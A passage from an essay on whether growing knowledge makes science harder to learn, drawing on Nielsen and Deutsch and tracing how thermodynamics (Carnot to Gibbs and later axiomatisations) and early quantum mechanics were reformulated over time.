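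Nielsen contrasts Hubble with the users of the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva that physicists built partly to look for the Higgs boson. To fully understand a result from the collider, a person would have to know particle physics, the engineering of the accelerator and its detectors, and the algorithms and statistics used to pick out a rare event. Four years before physicists announced that they had found the Higgs boson, Nielsen predicted that nobody would understand the discovery in the way that Hubble understood his.

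Nielsen's other example comes from pure mathematics, which needs no expensive machinery. A group is, roughly, the set of symmetries of an object. A simple group is one that mathematicians can't break down into smaller groups, much as they can't factor a prime number. The six rotations that leave a hexagon looking the same break down into a group of two and a group of three, but the five rotations of a pentagon don't break down. In 1983 mathematicians announced that they had a complete list of the finite simple groups. The list is fairly short, with a small number of infinite families and 26 exceptions. The proof that the list is complete took from 1955 to 1983 and fills some 500 journal articles by about 100 mathematicians. Mathematicians have been working on a simpler version, but Nielsen expected even this to be more than any one person could grasp.

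Many physicists know what the Higgs boson is, and many mathematicians know what the list of groups means, but according to Nielsen none of them understands the full set of reasons for believing the result. He excludes results that are merely long. Nobody has memorised the human genome, but some people understand every technique used to read it and lack only the routine work. He also excludes the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians outlined the proof and had a computer check more cases than they could check by hand, but those who know the proof regard the computer's part as routine.

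These examples support the claim that communities will understand what individuals do not, but not the claim that some theories are too hard for anyone to learn. A particle physicist could learn how the detectors and then the statistical analysis work, if she had enough years. No component of the discovery is too complex for humans to understand, and each has experts who can answer questions about it. In terms of the formula, s has become small while every part of K is still within somebody's reach.

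Nielsen worries mainly about errors. He compares large collaborations to markets, and tells a story about a Russian official who, soon after the Soviet Union broke up, asked the economist Paul Seabright who was in charge of London's bread supply. Nobody is, because prices combine what millions of buyers and sellers know. But when the participants share a mistake, prices reflect the mistake too, and eventually the market crashes. Scientists normally catch mistakes by reviewing each other's work and repeating experiments. This works well when an experiment is cheap, but less well when no single scientist could explain everything that was done.

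The proof about simple groups shows that the worry is reasonable. After it was announced in 1983, mathematicians found many small gaps and at least one serious one, which took two volumes and 1,300 pages to fill. A large community of experts had believed for years that an incomplete proof was complete. They did find the gap, however, and the list of groups did not have to change. In particle physics, two teams with separately built detectors each found the Higgs boson, which partly makes up for the lack of one person who could check everything. The teams still shared an accelerator and much of their theory, so a mistake in either could have misled both teams.

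Nielsen expected online collaboration and the use of computers for more than routine work to make such results more common. If both trends continued, he thought, some discoveries might be understood only by a group and its networked computers together. That would be a larger change than specialisation, because there might be no expert who could explain the computers' part.

### Deutsch on depth and breadth

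David Deutsch rejects the premise that there is more and more to learn. He begins *The Fabric of Reality* by recalling that he was told as a child that learned people in ancient times could know everything that was known, and that nobody can any longer. He refused to believe the second part. As an adult, he thinks that one person might understand everything that anyone understands, though not memorise every fact, and that science is slowly moving towards this state.

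Facts accumulate, but a new explanation can make older explanations unnecessary. Deutsch gives three ways this happens. A new theory can be both easier to understand and more accurate than the one it replaces, as when Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets. A new notation can simplify a subject. A single theory can also unite two earlier ones, as when Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell combined electricity and magnetism.

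Deutsch's clearest example is notation. Multiplying XIX by XVII in Roman numerals requires cumbersome methods that hardly anyone now remembers. In decimal notation, a child can split 19 × 17 into 19 × 10 = 190 and 19 × 7 = 133, then add them to get 323. This requires only the multiplication table up to nine and a rule for carrying, and the same procedure works for numbers of any length. According to Deutsch, a modern mathematician who had never heard of Roman numerals would lack some historical facts but would understand numbers just as well. He uses the term "demotion" for this change, in which what was once part of people's theory of numbers became a mere fact about symbols.

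Copernicus is a less convincing example than Deutsch suggests. He still described the planets' motions with circles moving on circles, as Ptolemy had, and Johannes Kepler later replaced these with ellipses. This does not refute Deutsch, since astronomy did become easier to learn, but the simplification took several generations.

Deutsch's longest example is the medieval master builder, who learned a large stock of habits and rules of thumb from his own master. He might use one of these rules to decide how thick to make a certain kind of wall, but it could fail badly for an unfamiliar design. A modern designer uses one theory for walls of any material, on land, underwater or on the Moon, and looks up the material's strength and elasticity. Deutsch concedes that this theory may be harder to learn than any single rule of thumb. But there are far fewer such theories, and they fit together, so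 he says that a modern architect's training takes no more time or effort than the master builder's did.

He gives no figures for this, and the comparison overlooks the division of work. The master builder was responsible for the whole cathedral, whereas a modern architect usually depends on structural engineers and on specialists in heating, electricity and fire safety. One person may well learn the theory of walls faster than a medieval apprentice learned the rules, while the building needs more experts than before. Jones found the same pattern among inventors.

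Deutsch accepts that science keeps extending into new areas and that this breadth makes it harder to understand everything, but he judges that overall "depth is winning". He notes that specialities can disappear, since nobody now needs a wheelwright to make wheels or a scribe to write letters. In medicine, he thinks much knowledge still consists of rules of thumb, so each new treatment gives doctors a further reason to specialise. As researchers find the same molecular mechanisms behind different diseases, he expects general theories to replace these rules. A doctor who meets a rare disease could then look up the facts and reason from the theory.

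Wigner's work on atomic spectra gives Deutsch good support. In the early 1920s physicists explained the spectra of more complicated atoms with rules that fitted the data but had no common foundation. Alonso describes how Wigner and others derived many of these rules from the single fact that the laws governing an atom do not change when we rotate it. A student who learns the mathematics of rotations can therefore derive rules that spectroscopists once had to memorise. She has fewer rules to remember but needs longer preparation, because she must first learn mathematics that many physicists in 1920 would not have counted as part of their subject.

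A deeper theory does not always let people drop the older one. *Science Quotes by Eugene Paul Wigner* includes his comparison of three theories of heat. He says that one can calculate almost everything crudely with thermodynamics; fewer things, more accurately, with kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules; and almost nothing exactly with statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter from the statistics of its particles. He was exaggerating, but physics students still learn all three. Statistical mechanics explains why the other two work, but it would be a poor replacement for thermodynamics for designing an engine.

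Deutsch himself allows for another source of growth. Astronomers once suspected that they would need new physics to explain quasars, the extremely bright objects at the centres of some galaxies. They now think a quasar is hot matter falling into a black hole, which existing theories can explain. In *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch says that this explanation was still new understanding, and that anyone who wants to understand all of astrophysics has to learn it separately. Explaining quasars took creative thought, whereas working out one more planet's orbit from the theory of gravity is mechanical and adds only a fact.

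Deutsch's rejection of reductionism, the view that science explains things by analysing them into smaller parts, also makes his goal harder to reach. He argues that many good explanations work at a higher level and do not follow from physics. For example, explaining why a certain copper atom is at the tip of the nose of Winston Churchill's statue in London involves the Second World War, the custom of honouring leaders with statues, and the fact that bronze contains copper. A complete theory of particles would not provide this explanation. If so, unification in physics does little to reduce what there is to learn in history, economics or biology, and each of these subjects needs deeper theories of its own. Deutsch expects that they will eventually fit together in a single theory of all subjects. He acknowledges that this can happen only if reality is highly unified, and nobody knows whether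 it is.

### Whether knowledge simply accumulates

Astronomy since Copernicus can support either side in this dispute, depending on what knowledge means. The range of things people can explain has grown fairly steadily, since the new astronomy explained what the old one did and went on to explain more. But the material a student has to master does not simply accumulate, because an astronomer no longer has to learn Ptolemy's system. The burden of knowledge depends on how much a person has to learn to explain a given range of things.

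A good theory compresses many facts into a short rule, much as a computer can store the first million square numbers as "multiply each whole number by itself". A computer can't do the same for the results of a million coin tosses, because they have no pattern, and even the shortest description of them will almost certainly be about as long as the list. Science can therefore keep extending its range without adding much to what people have to learn, but only where the world is full of patterns.

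Wigner also remarked, in the same collection of his sayings, that the world is too complicated for people to understand completely. They cope, he said, by treating much of the complexity as accidental and looking for simple laws in what remains. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, describes the motion of any planet but not how many planets the Sun has. Physicists can leave such accidents to a table of data, but biologists often have to understand them. The particular molecules that a cell uses to copy its genes or fight an infection are partly accidents of evolution, yet biologists need to know how they interact to make much progress. Deutsch's reply is therefore more convincing for physics than for biology, and his hopes for medicine depend on general mechanisms underlying most of the detail.

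People can also avoid learning something by leaving it to books, databases and instruments. A psychologist can run a statistical test without knowing the algorithm behind it. This lowers s with almost no drawback as long as the tool works and the task is routine. But when someone wants to improve the tool, or suspects that it has given a wrong answer, somebody has to understand it.

Specialisation also makes it harder to combine ideas from different fields, as many discoveries do. Wigner, for example, applied the mathematics of symmetry to the atom. Either one person must know both fields, or two people must know enough about each other's work to notice the connection. As each researcher learns a smaller share of what is known, fewer people can do this, even if each field has become easier to learn.

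## Thermodynamics from Carnot's engines to the textbook

Comparing versions of a theory from different decades can show whether it has become easier to learn. Classical thermodynamics, which assumes nothing about atoms, suits this comparison because physicists rewrote it several times between 1824 and 1878 while keeping most of its results.

### Carnot's argument and Clapeyron's diagram

In the 1820s steam engines worked mines, spun cotton and drove ships, but nobody knew whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from a given amount of heat. Sadi Carnot, a young French military engineer, tried to find out in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824). Like most physicists of his time, he took heat to be caloric, a fluid that flows between bodies and cannot be created or destroyed. He thought caloric did work in an engine by passing from the hot furnace to the cold condenser,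 as water does by falling over a mill wheel, and that all of it reached the condenser.

Carnot's main result was correct, even though no such fluid exists. He imagined a reversible engine, one that can run backwards through the same steps. Suppose it gets 250 units of work from a certain amount of heat. Running backwards, it uses 250 units of work to return that heat to the furnace. A better engine that got 300 units from the same heat could use 250 of them to drive the first engine backwards. All the heat would be back in the furnace, and 50 units of work would have come from nothing. Carnot ruled this out as perpetual motion, so no engine can do better than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. The argument is the same for steam, air or alcohol vapour, so the limit depends only on the temperatures.

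Hardly anyone noticed Carnot's book. The physicist Wolfram notes in *How Did We Get Here?* that it is mostly words, with a few formulas about gases. Ten years later the engineer Émile Clapeyron took up the theory. Truesdell recounts that Clapeyron praised the basic idea but complained that Carnot had used "a chain of difficult and elusive arguments" to reach results that mathematical analysis gave easily.

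Clapeyron supplied the algebra and also drew the engine's cycle on a graph of pressure against volume. First, a gas expands while the furnace keeps it hot. It then expands further without a supply of heat, and cools. Next, the piston compresses it while the condenser keeps it cool, and a final compression without the condenser warms it to its starting temperature. The four curves form a closed loop, and the area inside is the work the engine delivers. A rectangular loop is the simplest example. If a gas expands by 0.01 cubic metres at a pressure of 200,000 pascals, it does 2,000 joules of work. Pushing it back at 100,000 pascals takes 1,000 joules, which leaves a net 1,000 joules, the rectangle's width times its height. Clapeyron's readers could see on the graph the four steps that Carnot's readers had to keep in mind.

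Clapeyron changed Carnot's exposition but kept his postulates, including the existence of caloric, so his paper made a false theory of heat easier to learn. Wolfram thinks the paper is less original and rigorous than Clapeyron claimed, but William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, learned about Carnot's theory from it in Paris in 1845, when he couldn't get hold of Carnot's book.

### Two laws instead of one

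By then experiments had exposed a worse problem with the theory than its style. In the 1840s the English brewer James Joule produced heat by friction and other mechanical means, and found that the amount of heat was proportional to the work he put in. Carnot's proof had assumed that heat is a fluid that can be neither created nor destroyed, which cannot be true if people can make heat.

In January 1849 Thomson presented the theory to British readers in *An Account of Carnot's Theory of the Motive Power of Heat*. He knew about Joule's results and saw a further objection. Heat can also pass from a hot body to a cold one by conduction, without producing any work. If the passage of heat were equivalent to work, conduction would destroy work for good, which Thomson found hard to believe. But he thought giving up Carnot's principle would raise countless other difficulties. According to the Complete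 Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Josiah Willard Gibbs* (2008), Thomson called the choice of an axiom for the theory a "very perplexing question".

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius showed a year later that there was no need to choose between Carnot and Joule. Carnot had claimed both that an engine can do work only if heat passes from a warm body to a cold one and that no heat is lost on the way. In *On the Moving Force of Heat*, Clausius kept the first claim and dropped the second, which was the only one that contradicted Joule. In his version, an engine might take 1,000 joules of heat from the furnace, turn 250 of them into work and pass the other 750 to the condenser.

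This gave the theory two laws. The first is that heat and work can turn into each other at a fixed rate, so energy is never lost. The second is that heat does not pass by itself from a colder body to a warmer one. Thomson published his own versions of both in 1851.

Carnot's result now needed another proof. Suppose the engine that takes 1,000 joules and delivers 250 as work is reversible, and somebody claims to have a better one that needs only 500 joules for the same work and passes 250 to the condenser. If the better engine drives the reversible one backwards, the reversible one takes 750 joules out of the condenser and puts 1,000 into the furnace. Together, the two machines use no outside work and move 500 joules from the cold condenser to the hot furnace. The first law permits this because the energy adds up, but the second law forbids it. The proof is about as long as Carnot's, and anyone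 who could follow his can follow this one. Clausius added a postulate, but he made the theory easier to accept because its parts no longer contradicted each other.

The new theory did make one familiar idea harder. If heat is a fluid, every body contains a definite amount of it. Clausius pointed out that this can't be right if heat turns into work, because the heat a gas absorbs between two states depends on the order of the steps. We can check this with a mole of helium, about 4 grams, which starts at 300 kelvin and ends at 400 kelvin with twice the volume. (The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 273 K is the freezing point of water and 373 K its boiling point.)

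| Order of the steps | Heat to raise the temperature | Heat to double the volume | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm the gas, then let it expand at 400 K | 1,247 J | 2,305 J | 3,552 J |
| Let the gas expand at 300 K, then warm it | 1,247 J | 1,729 J | 2,976 J |

The gas ends up in the same state both times, but it absorbs 576 joules more heat in the first case. The extra heat goes into extra work, because a hotter gas pushes harder as it expands. The helium therefore doesn't contain a definite amount of heat, though people still talk about the heat in a cup of tea. Physicists say that a body has internal energy, and use "heat" only for energy moving from one body to another because of a temperature difference.

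### Disgregation and entropy

Something about the heat is nevertheless the same for both routes. If we divide the heat absorbed during the expansion by the temperature at which the gas absorbed it, we get 2,305/400 = 5.76 joules per kelvin in one case and 1,729/300 = 5.76 in the other. While the gas is warming up, its temperature keeps changing, so we have to divide each small portion of heat by the temperature at that moment and add up the results. This gives 3.59 on both routes. The total, 9.35 joules per kelvin, depends only on where the gas starts and where it ends. It is the change in the entropy of the gas, S, which a textbook defines in one line:

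dS = dQ / T

Here dQ is a small amount of heat that a body absorbs reversibly and T is its temperature in kelvin.

Clausius took fifteen years to get from his two laws to this quantity. In 1854 he had the ratio of heat to temperature, but applied it to engines that return to their starting state. In 1862 he introduced another quantity, disgregation, to deal with bodies that end up in a different state. It measures how far a body's particles are dispersed, so it is greater for water than for ice and greater still for steam. *Clausius' Disgregation* (Pellegrino, Ghibaudi and Cerruti, 2015) shows that he used it to reach his general mathematical form of the second law, three years before he named entropy. He treated entropy as the sum of two parts, one from the heat actually present in the body and one from its disgregation. For the mole of helium, the first part is 3.59 and the second is 5.76.

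Clausius regarded disgregation as the more fundamental idea and entropy as a convenient summary. In an 1867 lecture on the second law, he introduced entropy only at the end. Later textbooks put entropy first and dropped disgregation altogether. One likely reason is that physicists could seldom measure disgregation, though people could picture it. When water boils, some of the heat goes into pulling the molecules apart, and Clausius admitted that one usually knows only the sum of this heat and the heat that stays in the body. A physicist can calculate the change in entropy from just the heat that goes in and the temperature.

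Clausius took the name "entropy" from the Greek word for a transformation, and chose an ancient language so that the word could enter every modern one unchanged. In *The Mechanical Theory of Heat*, a collection of his papers that appeared in English in 1867, he also proposed two terms that did not last: "ergon" for work measured in units of heat, and "ergonized heat" for the heat a substance absorbs as it melts or boils. In the preface he conceded that readers had found many passages hard to understand. One critic had attacked the whole theory because he misunderstood a type of differential equation in it, so Clausius added a mathematical introduction to explain such equations. He later revised the work so heavily that Walter Browne, who translated the new version for publication in 1879, found the earlier translation almost no help.

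With entropy, the limit on engines takes two lines to derive. A reversible engine leaves the total entropy unchanged, so the furnace must lose as much entropy as the condenser gains. If the engine takes heat Qh at temperature Th and discards heat Qc at temperature Tc, then

Qh / Th = Qc / Tc

The work is the difference Qh − Qc, and the efficiency, the share of the heat that becomes work, is therefore

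efficiency = 1 − Tc / Th

For an engine working between boiling and freezing water, this is 1 − 273/373, or about 27%. At least 732 of every 1,000 joules of heat must go to waste, however good the engine is. Pellegrino and colleagues, citing the physicist Ingo Müller, report that Newcomen's early steam engine was about 2% efficient and Watt's 5 to 7%, while modern power stations are 45 to 50% efficient. Modern stations can exceed 27% because they use much hotter steam. With a condenser at 300 K, a station would need steam at 600 K or above to reach 50%, even with no other losses.

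Entropy also accounts for the loss that troubled Thomson. Suppose 1,000 joules pass by conduction from a large body at 400 K to a large body at 300 K. The hot body loses 1,000/400 = 2.5 joules per kelvin of entropy, and the cold one gains 1,000/300 = 3.33, so the total rises by about 0.83 joules per kelvin. Under the second law, total entropy can't fall, so the heat can't go back by itself. Thomson was right that conduction is wasteful. No energy has disappeared, but a reversible engine between the two bodies could have turned a quarter of the heat, 250 joules, into work. This lost work equals the increase in entropy multiplied by the lower temperature, 0.833 × 300.

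This calculation is now a beginner's exercise, but in the 1860s even leading physicists confused entropy with available energy. The Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait used the word "entropy" in an 1868 textbook for the energy available to do work. In the example, that energy falls by 250 joules while Clausius's entropy rises. James Clerk Maxwell repeated Tait's mistake in his *Theory of Heat* (1871), which his publisher intended for artisans and schoolchildren. The usefulness of entropy was not yet obvious either, and two German textbooks of 1874 and 1875, about ten years after Clausius named it, hardly used it at all.

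### Gibbs's new starting point

Maxwell corrected his book after reading two papers by Josiah Willard Gibbs, the professor of mathematical physics at Yale. Gibbs published both in 1873 and began the first with a modest remark about improving diagrams. But within a few paragraphs he had combined the two laws into a single equation for a fluid such as water or air:

dU = T dS − P dV

U is the fluid's internal energy, P its pressure and V its volume. The first term on the right is the heat the fluid absorbs, which by Clausius's definition is its temperature times the change in its entropy. The second is the work it does as it expands. All the quantities in the equation now describe the state of the fluid, so a physicist no longer has to ask how the fluid reached that state. The historian Klein, in *The Physics of J. Willard Gibbs in His Time*, considers this a change in the subject itself. Clausius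 and his contemporaries had studied the exchange of heat and work, whereas Gibbs studied the properties of matter in equilibrium, when its state no longer changes.

The change quickly paid off. Maxwell had wondered what fixes the pressure at which a liquid and its vapour can exist side by side, and had guessed that the difference in energy between them must be as large as possible. Gibbs proved that the temperatures and pressures must be equal, and that the differences in energy, entropy and volume must satisfy

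U₂ − U₁ = T(S₂ − S₁) − P(V₂ − V₁)

Boiling water at atmospheric pressure is one way to check the equation. Turning one kilogram into steam takes about 2,257 kilojoules of heat, the first term on the right. About 169 kilojoules go into pushing back the air to make room for the steam. The other 2,088 remain in the steam as internal energy, which is the left-hand side.

Gibbs treated the possible states of a substance as points on a surface whose coordinates are energy, entropy and volume. The slopes of the surface at each point give the temperature and pressure. Maxwell, who preferred geometry to algebra, liked the idea so much that he made a model of the surface for water and sent Gibbs a plaster cast. He told the Chemical Society that problems which had long defeated him and others "may be solved at once" with the help of Gibbs's surface. Clausius's equations contained much the same information,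 but Maxwell needed a version that suited his way of thinking.

### The memoir and the phase rule

Gibbs then extended the theory to chemistry in a memoir of about 300 pages, published in two parts in 1876 and 1878. Its basic idea is simple. The entropy of an isolated system tends to increase, so the system is in equilibrium once its entropy reaches a maximum. In *On the Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Substances*, an abstract he wrote for a wider audience in 1878, Gibbs remarked that physicists knew this principle but had done little with it.

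For example, two bodies at 400 K and 300 K in an insulated box are not in equilibrium, because moving one joule of heat from the hot one to the cold one raises the total entropy by 1/300 − 1/400, or about 0.0008 joules per kelvin. As more heat passes, the temperatures approach each other and each further joule adds less entropy. When the temperatures are equal, moving a little heat either way adds none, and the entropy has reached its maximum. The principle therefore implies what everybody already knew, that bodies in equilibrium have the same temperature. Gibbs showed in the same way that their pressures must be equal if a movable wall separates them.

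For chemistry he needed one more condition, because substances can also move from one part of a system to another. He defined a substance's potential, now called its chemical potential, as the energy the system gains per unit of the substance when a tiny amount is added and entropy and volume stay the same. At equilibrium, each substance must have the same potential wherever it is free to go. For instance, sugar stops dissolving in tea when its potential in the liquid equals its potential in the crystals.

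From these conditions Gibbs obtained the phase rule. A phase is a form of matter with uniform composition and state, such as ice, liquid water or steam, whatever its size or shape. If a system has C components, meaning substances whose amounts can vary independently, its condition depends on the temperature, the pressure and C potentials, which makes C + 2 quantities. Each phase supplies one equation that links them. With P phases, the number of quantities that somebody can still choose freely is therefore

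F = C − P + 2

For pure water, C is 1. Steam on its own has F = 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, so an engineer can set its temperature and pressure separately. When liquid water and steam are in equilibrium, F = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so the pressure fixes the boiling point. This is why water always boils below 100 °C on a high mountain. When ice, liquid and steam are all in equilibrium, F = 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so temperature and pressure are both fixed. This is the triple point, at 0.01 °C and about 0.6% of an atmosphere. A fourth phase would make F negative, so four phases of pure water can never be in equilibrium.

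Adding salt brings in a second component, so ice, brine and vapour together have F = 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. They can coexist over a range of temperatures, depending on how salty the brine is. The rule gives all these results without any data about water or salt. Counting the components still takes judgement, however. A mixture of hydrogen, oxygen and water vapour has three components when it is cold and the gases hardly react, but two when it is hot enough for them to combine and separate freely.

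### Why so few people could read Gibbs

A chemistry student can learn the phase rule in an afternoon, but almost none of Gibbs's contemporaries found it in his memoir, where he did not single it out. The French physicist Pierre Duhem said that Gibbs had to some extent hidden it among his algebraic formulas, and that the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals showed remarkable insight in spotting it. Duhem wondered how many other ideas in the memoir had gone undeveloped because nobody noticed them.

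Klein attributes the difficulty to Gibbs's spare, abstract style and his unwillingness to discuss examples or particular experiments. Gibbs wrote like a mathematician, including little that the argument didn't require, and did not say which problems had led him to it. A chemist had to understand the general theory first and then work out for himself what it meant for the salts and gases in his laboratory.

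In an 1892 letter, the English physicist Lord Rayleigh urged Gibbs to expand on his ideas, calling the memoir "too condensed and too difficult for most, I might say all, readers". Gibbs replied that he now found it too long, and that he had written it with too little sense of the value of time, his own or other people's. He refused every suggestion that he write an accessible treatise. He may have found it hard to imagine what a reader lacked, since anyone who already sees how the results follow from the principle will find most of the explanation unnecessary.

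Gibbs's memoir circulated among scientists, despite a popular story that it went unread. Chemistry World's *150 years of Gibbs' phase rule* describes one of the most important scientific ideas of the age as spending years "gathering dust". The memoir appeared in the obscure *Transactions of the Connecticut Academy*, but the academy exchanged the journal with some 170 learned societies, and Gibbs sent copies of his papers to leading scientists in many countries. His abstract appeared in the much better known *American Journal of Science*, and Maxwell lectured on the work in 1876.

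Alexander Naumann, a German chemist whose measurements Gibbs had used, received the first part of Gibbs's memoir and gave it nine lines in his survey of the year's chemistry. He reported that Gibbs started from energy and entropy and gave numerous mathematical derivations about the conditions under which material systems can exist. Of about 90 people who owned the memoir, only van der Waals developed its results; Maxwell understood them but died in 1879. Availability did matter to some extent, because Hermann von Helmholtz and Max Planck, who could probably have followed the memoir, worked out parts of the theory again in the 1880s without knowing that Gibbs had done so. But most chemists could not follow the memoir even if they had a copy.

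Chemists also lacked a reason to study Gibbs's theory. In the 1870s they had one theory of the heat that reactions give off and another of why reactions stop before completion, and the two did not fit together. Over the next decade August Horstmann, Helmholtz and Jacobus van 't Hoff applied thermodynamics to these problems case by case. Van 't Hoff started from chemical facts, such as the behaviour of membranes that let water through but not sugar, and took from thermodynamics only what he needed. So when Wilhelm Ostwald translated Gibbs's papers into German in 1892, chemists already knew the problems that the general theory solved. Ostwald thought Gibbs had determined the form and content of chemistry for a century to come.

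Gibbs's postulates stayed the same between 1878 and 1892, while his readership changed and other people supplied the examples he had left out. A work that Rayleigh thought too hard for everyone became part of an ordinary chemist's education, which supports the optimists. The episode also shows that time alone does not make a theory easier. Gibbs declined to explain his theory, so others had to, and at least two of the ablest physicists in Europe spent time rediscovering what he had already published.

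### Harder foundations and a stubborn word

Later work on the foundations of thermodynamics went in the other direction. In 1909 the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory set out to derive the theory without engines or perpetual motion. He started from the principle that, close to any state of a system, there are other states it can't reach while it is thermally insulated. For example, stirring a gas in an insulated flask warms it, but nobody can return the gas to its original volume at a lower temperature than it started with unless they let heat out. From this principle and a theorem about differential expressions, Carathéodory derived the existence of entropy and absolute temperature. His argument relies on the same kind of mathematics that had confused Clausius's critic.

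In 1999, Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason went further by not taking even heat and temperature as given. They began by asking which states of a system can lead to which others when the only lasting effect on the surroundings is that a weight has risen or fallen. From axioms about this relation, they proved that one can give every state a number, its entropy, so that a change of this kind is possible only if the number does not go down. The entropy is unique apart from the choice of a unit and a zero.

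Both versions state more clearly than Clausius did what the second law assumes, but they are much harder to read. A physics student who had to begin with either would find thermodynamics harder than Clapeyron's readers did. Most introductory courses instead teach the engines and the one-line definition of entropy, and leave the rigorous proofs to specialists. The theory has become easier to learn and use, even though a complete account of why it holds has become harder to follow. Its history therefore supports the claim that theories get simpler only if "simpler" means easier to learn and use.

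Even the ordinary version is still not clear to everyone who uses it. Pellegrino and colleagues quote the philosopher Jos Uffink on the long-standing confusion about the second law. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to clarify the law, but its report did not settle the matter. In 1941 the physicist Percy Bridgman complained that there were almost as many formulations of it as there had been discussions of it. In 2001 Uffink found it still so obscure that people kept trying to explain it. This disagreement among specialists is evidence that a century and a half of teaching has not removed every difficulty, though it need not trouble engineers, whose calculations come out the same however the law is worded.

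Students can usually calculate a change in entropy before they can say what entropy is. They know temperature and volume from daily life, but there is no meter for entropy, and it is not obvious what dividing heat by temperature measures. Many teachers therefore turn to molecules, as Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann did in the nineteenth century. When a gas doubles its volume, each molecule has twice as many places to be, so N molecules have 2ᴺ times as many possible arrangements. Boltzmann's entropy is a constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so it rises by N · k · ln 2. For a mole of helium this is 5.76 joules per kelvin, which equals the change in the part of the entropy that Clausius called disgregation. Teaching entropy this way brings back, in a better form, the picture that textbooks had dropped, but students must learn some probability theory to use it.

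The molecular picture also raises puzzles. Suppose a wall separates a mole of helium from a mole of neon at the same temperature and pressure. Removing the wall lets each gas spread through twice the volume, and the entropy rises by 2 × 5.76 = 11.5 joules per kelvin. If there is helium on both sides, the entropy does not rise. Gibbs noticed that the increase is the same however similar the two gases are, so long as they are not identical. But if entropy measures how mixed up things are, one would expect two nearly identical gases to give almost no increase. The calculation is easy, but explaining the result requires a careful account of what makes two states of a gas different. Gibbs intended to write a chapter called "On Entropy as Mixed-up-ness" for a new edition of his papers, but he died in 1903 and left only the title.

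## Quantum mechanics from Heisenberg's paper to the textbook

The history of quantum mechanics is a harder test of the claim that theories become easier to learn as people rewrite them. Carnot's first readers knew what a steam engine looked like, whereas quantum mechanics deals with things nobody had seen, and Heisenberg began it in 1925 by giving up on picturing them.

### Orbits with extra rules

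In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr described the hydrogen atom as an electron circling a nucleus. Newton's mechanics allows an orbit of any size, but Bohr permitted only some, which he numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their energies in electronvolts, a unit suited to atoms, are

E = −13.6 / n²

The atom gives off light when its electron jumps to a lower orbit, and the light's frequency is the energy released divided by Planck's constant, h. A jump from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts, which produces the red line in hydrogen's spectrum.

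Bohr and the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld turned this into a general recipe, now known as the old quantum theory. A physicist first worked out the possible motions with Newton's mechanics and then kept only those that met a quantum condition:

∮ p dq = nh

The left-hand side adds up the momentum p over the distance q covered in one cycle. For a weight on a spring with energy E and angular frequency ω (2π times the number of swings per second), the sum is 2πE/ω. The allowed energies are then E = nħω, where ħ is h/2π.

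The recipe worked for atoms with one electron but failed for helium, which has two. Bohr first modelled helium with its two electrons on opposite sides of a ring. The nucleus attracts each electron with a charge of 2. The other electron repels it from twice the distance, which reduces the effective charge to 2 − 1/4 = 1.75. Removing both electrons should then take 2 × 13.6 × 1.75² = 83.3 electronvolts, which is only about 5% above the measured value of 79.0. But for removing just the first electron, the model gives 28.9 electronvolts, which is 17% above the measured 24.6.

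Physicists tried more elaborate orbits, but *Rise and fall of the old quantum theory* (2008) reports that enormous calculations by several of them did not improve on Bohr's first value. *Blurred orbits and blurred particles* (2025) describes how Heisenberg and Max Born, his professor at Göttingen, borrowed the methods astronomers use for planets that disturb each other's orbits. They hoped to settle whether any model of helium could work under the quantum rules. Their results for helium atoms with extra energy were even worse.

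*Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (Heilbron and Rovelli, 2023) describes the atom in Sommerfeld's 1919 textbook as a hive of electrons on synchronised orbits. In 1924 Bohr and two colleagues proposed that single atomic events need not conserve energy, but experiments soon refuted this. In May 1925 the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote that physics was "once again very wrong" (quoted in APS News, *June/July 1925*, 2025).

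Atomic physics grew more complicated in those years because physicists kept adding rules to a theory whose basic idea, the orbit, was wrong. An observer might have mistaken this trend for a sign that the field was becoming too complicated to understand.

### Heisenberg's tables

Heisenberg proposed to drop electron orbits from the theory of the atom, because nobody had observed an electron's position inside an atom or the time it takes to complete an orbit. Experimenters could measure the frequency and brightness of each spectral line, and he set out to build a theory from such quantities alone. Aitchison, MacManus and Snyder (2004), in *Understanding Heisenberg's 'magical' paper of July 1925*, follow his reasoning step by step.

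In classical physics, an electron that repeats the same motion radiates at a fundamental frequency ω and its overtones 2ω, 3ω and so on, much as a violin string sounds. Its position is a sum of vibrations at these frequencies, and the square of each vibration's amplitude determines how strongly it radiates. An atom's frequencies do not form such a series, because each belongs to a jump between two states. Heisenberg therefore gave each amplitude two labels, so that X(n, m) is the amplitude for a jump from state n to state m. Its square determines how likely the jump is. He saw no meaningful way to add these amplitudes into a position, so he let the whole table of them represent the position. Aitchison and colleagues call this the first of his "magical jumps".

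He then needed a table for the square of the position, since the energy of a stretched spring depends on it. The frequencies provided a clue. In hydrogen, a jump from state 3 to state 2 releases 1.89 electronvolts and a jump from 2 to 1 releases 10.20. Together they make 12.09, which is the energy of a direct jump from 3 to 1. Frequencies therefore combine when one jump starts where the other ends. Heisenberg thought it "almost necessary" for amplitudes to combine in the same way:

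(x²)(n, m) = Σ X(n, k) · X(k, m)

The sign Σ means adding the products for every state k the atom could pass through on its way from n to m.

Oddly, under this rule a product can depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose one table has the entries X(3, 2) = 2 and X(2, 1) = 1, another has Y(3, 2) = 1 and Y(2, 1) = 3, and all their other entries are zero. In the product xy, the entry for the jump from 3 to 1 is 2 × 3 = 6. In yx it is 1 × 1 = 1. Heisenberg called this dependence on order a "significant difficulty", but it turned out to be the essential new idea in the paper.

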